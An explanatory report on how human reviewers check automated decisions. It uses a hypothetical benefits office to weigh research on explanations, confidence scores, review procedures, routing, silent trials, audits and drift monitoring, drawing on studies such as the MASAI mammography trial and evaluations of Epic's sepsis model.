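*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more errors when they can see how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Some also saw the calculation, which in the simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

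One apartment had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued the two extra bathrooms at $700,000, which made its price far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the calculation corrected this price less than people who saw only the prediction. The result was the same in the second experiment, which scaled prices down to American averages. Participants understood the simple model, since they were better at guessing what it would predict, but this didn't help them notice its mistake.

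The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned, except among people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning helped people correct the model whether or not they could see its calculation.

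The participants were not property experts, and an official who used the same rules every day might find them less distracting. The experiments also partly support Rudin. A model with two inputs was nearly as accurate as one with eight, and the researchers could design the odd apartment because they had read the model and seen how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. Readability helped the researchers, who were looking for a weakness in the model and had plenty of time.

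### Explanations that persuade

People given an explanation may do better than they would alone just because it persuades them to follow an accurate system. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tried to rule this out by choosing tasks on which people and the system were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test.

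On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Also highlighting the words that had most influenced the answer didn't help (88%), and explanations written by a person did no better. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, people corrected more of the system's mistakes when they saw an explanation, perhaps because most of those mistakes were obvious to them anyway.

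More recent results are similar. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with advice based on several types of data, found that explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

If the benefits office had these rates, explanations would lead officials to reject about 460 fewer correct decisions a month and let through about five more errors. The total number of mistakes would fall sharply, but only because officials would agree more often with a system that is right 98% of the time. A manager might wrongly conclude that they had become better at finding errors. The office could reduce the total even more by removing officials' power to object.

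The effect of explanations also varies with the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that on visual puzzles, people who saw explanations corrected the fewest errors and those who saw probabilities corrected the most, although the differences were not statistically significant. On another task, people who saw explanations did best on both right and wrong answers.

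### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Fok and Weld explain the disappointing results by arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the system's judgement, but the reader still has to read the rest to know whether the judgement is right. But if a system answers "Ulm" when asked where Einstein was born and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer in seconds.

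Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanation did not allow people to verify the answer, and people with the system did no better than the better of the two alone. In the five where it did allow verification, people with the system did better than either alone. In the other three, they also did better, but so did people who saw only the answer and a confidence score. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known, so the list summarizes their theory more than it tests it.

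*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the system's route to that exit, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced these mistakes, because following a line was much easier than solving the maze. Writing out the same route as "left, up, right" didn't help, because people had to trace it square by square. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. A larger payment for right answers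 also reduced mistakes, so people seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

These explanations were unusual because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. If a wage is misreported as £1,400, the figure looks ordinary, and the official has to open the payslip to find the error.

#### Showing the evidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. A fact-checking system judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. On the 280 where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time.

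The researchers then gave raters different kinds of help with those 280 sentences. Search results and quoted evidence helped when the system was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the system's verdict, reasoning and confidence led people to follow the system too readily. When the system decided the cases it was confident about and people with only the evidence decided the rest, 91.3% of answers overall were right, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. But as raters became more practised, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

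People also seem to prefer evidence to explanations. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use a system's verdict on factual claims or do more research. Whether or not they saw an explanation, participants overwhelmingly named the underlying documents as the most useful information, although they used them less when they had an explanation. Everyone could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions. Ease of access also matters. In earlier research cited in the paper, people who had to follow links to the sources did so only 22–28% of the time.

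On the whole, the evidence supports Fok and Weld's claim. But the claim is hard to disprove because they treat verification as a matter of degree, so almost any explanation that helps could count as having made checking a little easier. The warning about the odd apartment also helped people by making them look at the case again, even though it didn't verify any price. So an office should consider warnings as well as explanations.

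### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the simplest thing to display beside an answer, and it is useful only if it is accurate. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that of the outputs it marks as 90% sure, 90% are right. Suppose the benefits system gives each decision one of three confidence scores and is perfectly calibrated:

| Stated confidence | Decisions a month | Right | Wrong |
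|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,000 | 8,910 | 90 |
| 90% | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,800 | 200 |

If the audit found 180 errors among the 9,000 instead of 90, the system would be overconfident, because decisions marked 99% would be right only 98% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough either, because a system that marked every decision as 98% sure would be perfectly calibrated here, but its scores wouldn't help the official choose which files to read.

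With the scores in the table, she could read the 1,000 less confident decisions and find up to 110 errors. She would miss the other 90 even though the system is perfectly calibrated, because 1% of the 9,000 more confident decisions are also wrong.

Those 90 errors may also have a common cause. Suppose they include the 40 wrongful refusals from the fault that doubles some wages. The fault affects 60 claims, and the system marks all of them as 99% sure because a doubled wage looks like any other wage. It is right in only 20 of them. The calibration table doesn't show this because the other 8,940 confident decisions are right slightly more than 99% of the time, which keeps the overall rate at 99%. Confidence measures how clearly the recorded facts point to an answer, and the system can't detect when a fact was recorded wrongly.

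The share of errors that escape in this way varies a lot. In the sample of beer reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, the more confident half of the system's answers contained one of its eight errors. The figures from Jain and colleagues imply that their fact-checker made about 236 errors, and that more than half of them, about 125, were in cases it was confident enough to decide alone. Sending the doubtful cases to people still raised overall accuracy.

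#### Two scores for the same applicant

A score can look more certain than it is, even without a stated confidence, because another equally good model might have given a different score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied this at a selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models to predict whether an applicant would be admitted, one trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants.

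For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. Among applicants whose scores differed between models, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The officers seem not to have followed the score mechanically. They may have ignored it, or used it but paid little attention to small differences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

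The result is also less precise than it first appears. The data are compatible with an effect of up to about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, and an increase from 4% to 5% would matter a good deal to an applicant near the borderline.

The officers saw a single score and did not know that a second model gave a different one. The experiment therefore shows how they responded when the uncertainty was hidden from them. They might have behaved differently if the screen had shown "4 or 7, depending on the model". An office that wants to know whether such a display helps will have to test it.

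### What to show in the benefits office

The office should show the official what she needs to test a decision against a document, and leave out material that only makes the decision sound reasonable. For a refusal, the screen should show the failed condition beside the document that decides it, as in the near-certificate described earlier. If this cuts each check from 12 minutes to four, it saves 200 hours a month on 1,500 refusals. For a grant, the screen should list every condition with its document.

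It should also show a short warning when something about the claim is unusual, such as a corrected wage report or two paydays in one period. The warning about two paydays would have appeared on Danielle Johnson's file. The warnings need to be rare, because an official who sees one on every other file will soon stop reading them.

The reviewer's screen should leave out feature weights and the full rules. Specialists, lawyers and claimants should be able to read these elsewhere, since they are more likely than the reviewer to have the time and reason to find a fault in the method.

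Showing the system's confidence helped people judge beer reviews, but it was also part of the display that led fact-checkers to follow the system too readily. The office can start by using confidence and the type of claim to choose which files to review, without showing reviewers the confidence number. Its random audit should still include files from the 9,000 high-confidence decisions.

Before adopting any new display, the office should test it on files whose right answers it already knows. If officials accept more of the system's right decisions and more of its wrong ones, the display has made them more trusting without making them better at finding errors.

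## Arrange when the reviewer sees the system's answer

The benefits office can also decide when its official sees the system's answer. It can show the answer as soon as she opens a file, or hold it back until she has recorded her own. It can keep the two answers separate and call in a colleague when they differ, or let the system decide most claims and send her only the rest. The arrangement may change how many errors the same official catches with the same documents, and it may triple the time the work takes her office.

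### The system answers first

Usually, the system recommends an answer, and the official compares it with the file, then approves or overrides it. This takes her 12 minutes, instead of the 30 she needs to decide a claim from the documents, because she only has to look for something that contradicts the recommendation.

The recommendation may also change how much evidence the reviewer wants. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone. Others received a recommendation based on GPT-4's answers, which were right 70% of the time. Another group used a hypothesis-driven design, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainties but gave no recommendation.

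All the groups were about equally accurate, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Compared with people working alone, their criterion (c) was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower with an explanation added. In the hypothesis-driven group it was 0.09 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That group took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people with a bare recommendation.

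Benk and Miller warn that a lower threshold could mean more false accusations in forensic work. But people working alone were very cautious (their criterion, c, was about 1.16) and must have missed many themes, so a lower threshold may have corrected some of that caution. The evidence that the hypothesis-driven design protects people better is also weak. People's criterion differed by only 0.10 between that design and the bare recommendation, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.06.

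Another remedy keeps the system's answer first and adds a warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly divided 72 physicians trained in AI into two groups. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw a "nudge" that showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging those from three language models from different families.

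The nudged group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it can't show which one helped. Besides encouraging the physicians to think, the traffic light showed them which recommendations other models had rated as doubtful. That makes it closer to a second opinion, and it would fail wherever the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, just as separately written programs sometimes share errors.

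A warning light is also less informative when errors are rare. Suppose a light in the benefits office turned red for 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones. It would mark 160 wrong decisions and 980 right ones a month, so about six out of seven red lights would be false alarms.

### The reviewer answers first

The office could instead first show the official the payslips and letters without a recommendation. After she records "grant" or "refuse", the screen shows the system's answer, and she can change hers. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), medicine and aviation used such procedures first, for example checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

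Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some participants had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people picked out the right ingredient:

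| Meals | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI's suggestion for a meal was wrong, forcing helped people resist it, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

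Overall accuracy hardly changed even though people caught more of the AI's mistakes, which suggests that forcing also led them to reject more of its right suggestions. For meals the AI got right, the averages imply that people were right about 72% of the time when they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% of the time with forcing, though this difference may be partly chance. If the same changes occurred in the benefits office, officials would correct 38 more errors a month but overturn 490 more right decisions. Forcing is more attractive for a system that is wrong a quarter of the time than for one that is wrong 2% of the time.

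Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped people who don't. This difference appeared on the stricter measure, which required participants to choose the best replacement as well as the ingredient to remove. Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying that ingredient. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the system's suggestion was wrong. If an office chooses the procedure its staff prefer, it might therefore choose the less safe one.

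Later results are mixed. Answering first helped people who had been distracted by a transparent model of apartment prices, but it didn't help the doctors and students who listened to heart sounds.

A larger analysis suggests why the benefit is small. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten datasets in which people had made judgements with and without a system's advice. In six of them, the same people judged each case alone before they judged it with advice. Across all ten, the researchers estimated that when people disagreed with the system, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time if the system was wrong. Forming an answer first may therefore help reviewers keep their correct judgements, but they also keep many of their wrong ones.

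In the benefits office, this could cancel out almost all the value of the system's advice. Suppose an official working alone decides 90% of the 1,000 irregular claims correctly, and her errors are unrelated to the system's 155. She will be right and the system wrong in about 140 claims. If she switches to the system's answer in 20% of these, she adds 28 errors. She will be wrong and the system right in about 85 claims, and if she switches in 34% of these, she removes 29 errors. After more than 500 hours of work, she ends the month with 99 errors instead of 100.

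The office may still find the procedure useful for a sample of claims. It keeps officials practised at deciding for themselves, and their recorded first answers show how accurate officials are without the system.

### Two separate answers and a tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree" to get around the reviewer's reluctance to change her mind. A person and the system each decide the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

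Suppose that people are right 80% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and all their errors are unrelated:

| First person | System | Share of cases | What happens | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72% | They agree | 72% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | Second person decides | 6.4% |
| Wrong | Right | 18% | Second person decides | 14.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | They agree | 0% |
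| Total | | 100% | | 92.8% |

In general, if p is the accuracy of each person and m is the accuracy of the system, the tree's accuracy is

pm + p(1 − m)p + (1 − p)mp.

Here the accuracy is 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 0.928, which is better than the people or the system alone. The second person decides 26% of the cases, so the average case needs 1.26 people. The final answer is wrong in 7.2% of all cases, made up of 5.2% that the second person gets wrong and 2% where the first person and the system agree on the wrong answer, so nobody looks again.

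#### The tree against ordinary advice

The ten datasets contained 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. Berger and colleagues simulated the tree rather than testing it live. For each case, they took the answers of people who had worked without advice, combined every possible pair of these answers with the system's answer, and calculated how often the tree would have been right. They compared this with the accuracy of people who had received advice.

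The tree did better on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. The second person had to decide 22% of the cases for book reviews and 49% for fake hotel reviews.

The tree was right more often than people with advice on average, but less often in the cases that matter most to a reviewer, those where the system was wrong. Its accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower than theirs in those cases, but about 10 points higher when the system was right. Its average was higher because the systems were right 77% of the time.

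When the system was right in a disagreement, tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time, about twice the rate at which people adopted correct advice that contradicted them. But tie-breakers rejected the system only 47% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 80% for people who received its answer as advice. The cases the system got wrong were apparently hard for the tie-breakers too. An office that mainly wants to avoid a system's rare and serious mistakes might therefore prefer ordinary advice, even if the tree makes fewer mistakes overall.

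The results depend heavily on who breaks the tie. In five studies where Berger and colleagues could compare the same people with and without advice, even the least accurate third of participants did 17 points better in a tree with a highly accurate tie-breaker than with advice. With a tie-breaker from the least accurate third, everyone did slightly worse than with advice. An office with a few very good officials should use them to settle disagreements.

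A live office might get different results. The first official may take less care if she knows that a colleague will settle disagreements, and the colleague may assume that the system is usually right. The tie-breakers in the data had seen neither answer, so to match those conditions the office would have to hide both answers from the colleague and mix some undisputed claims with the disputed ones.

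In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried a different way of combining separate answers. The clinician and an AI system each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. This saves a second clinician's time, but it is less independent than the tree because the AI describes its own disagreements with the clinician.

#### When people and the system make the same mistakes

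The 92.8% figure holds only if errors are unrelated, but they are often related because everyone sees the same blurred image or the same false wage report. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows how to adjust the calculation. It measures how closely answers are related with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they are identical. In the example, a person and the system would agree on 74% of cases by chance. A kappa of 0.3 raises this to about 82%.

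Their model treats the second person as copying the first person's answer in a certain share of cases and deciding independently in the rest. The copying stands for anything that makes their answers similar, whether or not anyone actually copies. With a kappa of 0.3, the second person "copies" 30% of the time. She can correct the first person's mistake only in the other 70% of cases, and she is right in 80% of those, so her chance of correcting it is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. A similar calculation puts the system's accuracy on cases the first person gets wrong at 70.5%, instead of 90%.

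| | Unrelated errors | Kappa of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First person and system both right | 72% | 75.9% |
| Second person needed | 26% | 18.2% |
| First person and system both wrong | 2% | 5.9% |
| Accuracy of the tree | 92.8% | 87.3% |

When errors are related, the tree is less accurate than the system alone, which is right 90% of the time. A manager could easily mistake the change for an improvement, because disagreements fall from 26% to 18% and the process looks smoother and cheaper, even though the share of wrong answers that nobody examines again almost triples.

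Real data followed this pattern. Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six datasets in which both people and machines had made mistakes on cases with known answers. In all six, the tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28–44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the machine alone. The tree is therefore a good way to improve people's decisions where the law or the public requires a person to approve each one. An office that only wants the fewest errors, and has a system that clearly outperforms its staff, may do better without the tree.

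For the 1,000 irregular claims, the tree looks promising because officials are more accurate than the system there. If officials are right 90% of the time, the tree would leave about 38 errors if their mistakes are unrelated to the system's, and about 75 if kappa is 0.3, compared with 155 from the system alone. For the straightforward claims, however, the tree would take more than 4,500 hours and increase errors from 45 to about 89, if officials are right 97.8% of the time and kappa is again 0.3.

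The office can also adjust the tree to avoid one type of error. If the system always answered "grant", every refusal by the first official would go to the second, and the office would refuse a claim only when both officials did. If it always answered "refuse", a grant would need both officials to agree. The office can choose a point between these extremes by adjusting how often the system answers "refuse".

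### Sending only some cases to people

All these procedures take less work if people review fewer cases. A routing rule lets the system decide some cases alone and sends the rest to a person.

The simplest rule is to check the decisions the system is least sure of first, and stop when finding another error is no longer worth the time. In the earlier calibration example, where each check takes 12 minutes, an official would need an hour to find each error among the decisions marked 80% sure, two hours among those marked 90% and 20 hours among those marked 99%, even if she caught them all. This rule would still miss errors the system was confident about, such as the doubled wages.

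A rule based on risk also accounts for the harm an error would do. Suppose the system estimates a 99% chance that a refusal is correct and a 95% chance that a grant is correct. A wrong refusal would cost a family £3,000, and a wrong grant would cost the office £500. The expected loss is £30 for the refusal and £25 for the grant, so the official should check the refusal first, even though it has the higher estimated chance of being correct.

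Deferral helps only if the person is likely to do better than the system on the cases she receives. People did better on the Gemini sentences that the fact-checking system was least sure about. But a claim that is hard for the software may be as hard for an official, so an office should test its staff before sending them the difficult claims.

#### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Routing can also determine how many people look at a case. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each scan. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a system that assigned each scan to one radiologist or two. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

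*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 105,900 women who entered the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

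| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that, in earlier results from the trial, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. A hospital would get the same reduction if one radiologist instead of two read about 88 of every 100 scans.

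The headline's claim about interval cancers is too strong. The researchers set out to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it. The rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

The improvement in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. According to The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other (338 compared with 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light during the follow-up period. Some may have been dangerous cancers that screening caught unusually early, and others may have been too slow-growing to cause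 harm. Longer follow-up could help to distinguish them.

MASAI is still much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment with planted errors, because it tested a complete procedure on real patients and measured what happened to them. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the routing and how much from the marks on the scans. Every scan was read by at least one radiologist, so the results give little support for letting a system clear patients by itself.

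### Matching the arrangement to the aim

The table applies the arrangements to the benefits office. The first three rows cover the 1,000 irregular claims, of which the system decides 155 wrongly. The system-first row uses the official's earlier catch rate of 60% and false-rejection rate of 5%. The next two rows assume an official working alone is right 90% of the time. Small differences between the rows mean little, and the office would have to replace these figures with its own before choosing an arrangement.

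| Arrangement | Aim it suits | Staff time a month | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| System first | Checking many recommendations cheaply | 200 hours | About 104: 62 that the official accepts and 42 that she creates |
| Reviewer first | Keeping officials in practice and measuring their own accuracy | A little over 500 hours | About 99, mostly her own mistakes that she keeps after seeing the right answer |
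| Separate answers with a tie-breaker | Reducing total errors where people are about as accurate as the system or better | About 580–610 hours | About 38 if errors are unrelated and 75 with a kappa of 0.3, including 16–49 on which the first official and the system agree |
| Routing | Spending staff time where errors are most likely or most harmful | None for the 9,000 straightforward claims | 45 in the claims nobody reads, plus those left by the arrangement used for the other 1,000 |

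## Keep testing the system and its reviewers

The benefits office compared its review arrangements using assumed figures for how often its officials are right and how many errors they catch. To replace these with measured figures, it has to keep testing the system and the officials, because both can change.

Checking files one at a time will not reveal most changes. Suppose the system's error rate rises from 2% to 3%. An official who checks 50 random files a day, and recognises every error, used to find about one error a day and now finds about three every two days. She is unlikely to notice, because she already found two or more errors on about a quarter of days. Unequal treatment is just as hard to see. If the system wrongly refuses 3% of claimants under 25 and 1% of everyone else, no single refusal shows the difference. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign the monitoring of drift and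 of fairness between groups to people who look at results over days or weeks.

### Run the system silently first

In a silent trial, an organisation runs a new system on its current cases but hides the outputs from the people making the decisions. *The silent trial*, by Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), describes this kind of trial as a bridge between developing a medical AI system and using it on patients. The benefits office could run one for a month, with officials deciding all 10,000 claims as before while the software stored its own answers.

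The office would then compare the two. Suppose officials are wrong in 3% of claims and the system in 2%, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 488 claims. If specialists decide those again, they will find the system right in 294 and the officials right in 194. At 30 minutes per claim, this will take 244 hours. The officials and the system will also agree on the wrong decision in about six claims, or more if they tend to make the same mistakes, so the specialists should also reopen a random sample of the claims on which the two agree.

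A silent trial tests the system on the office's own claimants and data, so it provides local evidence that a supplier's accuracy figure does not. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the lack of such evidence a major gap in medicine. But the trial cannot show how officials will respond to the system's outputs, because they never see them.

#### The Epic sepsis model

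One medical model shows how much local results can differ. Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to American hospitals, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, meaning that in a pair of patients, one with sepsis and one without, it gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Epic's fact sheet had put that figure at 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. With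 alerts set at a score of 6, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and 88% of the patients it flagged did not have it.

The two sets of figures measured different things. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The Michigan team also ignored scores from after a doctor had intervened. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could look accurate by raising a patient's score after a doctor had ordered treatment, when the warning was of little use.

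Tests of the Epic sepsis model elsewhere gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

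Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals used it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, with the original running silently alongside it. The new version did better at all four.

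| Health system | AUC of new version | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Even with the right threshold, most alerts are false because sepsis is uncommon. Of every 1,000 Michigan patients, about 41 have sepsis. The model flags 25 of them, along with about 163 of the 959 patients without sepsis.

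These results may still overstate how well the new version works. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. The researchers also counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may have prompted some of those orders. A fully silent trial of the new version would have avoided this problem, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts and couldn't switch them off. The researchers also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

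### Audit a random sample

Once the system is in use, the office needs to keep running its random audit, in which specialists decide each case without seeing the system's answer.

A sample without errors doesn't prove that there are none. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random decisions are all right is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance at 5%:

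(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If specialists find no errors in 300 decisions, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% or higher would produce a clean sample of 300 less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

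The rule assumes that the specialists recognise every error in the sample. If they recognise only 80%, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (0.8 × 300), or 1.25%. If they misread the law and the software applies the same misreading, the audit will find no errors, however many people the office is wrongly refusing.

The same reasoning shows how large a sample the office needs to find a rare fault. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects one decision in a thousand, it needs

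1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup> = 0.95,

which gives an n of about 3,000. That is 1,500 hours of work. The fault that doubles some wages causes 40 wrong refusals in 10,000 decisions, so about 750 cases would be enough. Those 750 would contain about 15 errors, of which only three would come from the fault, and someone would still have to notice what the three had in common. Tests on altered copies of files are a much cheaper way to find faults that the office can imagine. The audit is for the ones it can't.

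#### Sample small groups separately

Reviewers may learn almost nothing about a small group from a random sample. Suppose 400 of the month's claimants are self-employed and the system decides 15% of their claims wrongly. A sample of 300 from all 10,000 decisions will include about 12 of these claims, and there is a 14% chance that none of the 12 was decided wrongly.

The office could instead audit 100 claims from self-employed people and 200 from everyone else. If it finds 15 errors among the 100 and three among the 200, the error rates are 15% and 1.5%. It can't simply add the errors together, because 18 in 300 is 6%, about three times the true rate. It has to weight each rate by the size of its group:

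0.04 × 15% + 0.96 × 1.5% = 2.04%.

Dividing the sample into many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If the office tests 20 groups, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. The office should therefore respond to a bad result for one group by drawing a second sample from it. It also needs to ask why the groups differ. When Wong and colleagues compared the new sepsis model's accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity, the differences mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group.

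### Watch for drift

An audit shows how accurate the system was only in the month it covers. Accuracy may change afterwards because the law changes, an employer reports wages in a new format, or the supplier updates the software.

A control chart helps the office tell drift from chance. The office plots the number of errors in each month's audit and draws a line at a level that chance would rarely reach. With an error rate of 2%, a sample of 300 contains six errors on average. The standard deviation, a measure of the usual variation, is

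√(300 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 2.4.

By convention, the line goes three standard deviations above the average, at 13.3, so the office investigates when it finds 14 errors or more. If nothing has changed, that will happen about once in 25 years.

A chart with so few false alarms is slow to detect real changes. If the error rate doubles to 4%, each month's audit has about a one in three chance of finding 14 or more errors, so the office will take about three months on average to detect the change. It can detect smaller changes by adding months together. Suppose five audits find 10, 11, 9, 12 and 11 errors. None reaches 14, but the total is 53, compared with an expected 30. The line for five months is about 46, so the office should investigate.

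Some figures need no audit and are available sooner, such as the share of claims refused, the average award and the number of empty fields. Suppose refusals among the straightforward claims rise from 1,500 a month to 1,700. Chance alone would usually move the figure by about 35, so something has changed. The software may have a fault, or a local factory may have started hiring. The office should check some of the new refusals before concluding that the system is at fault.

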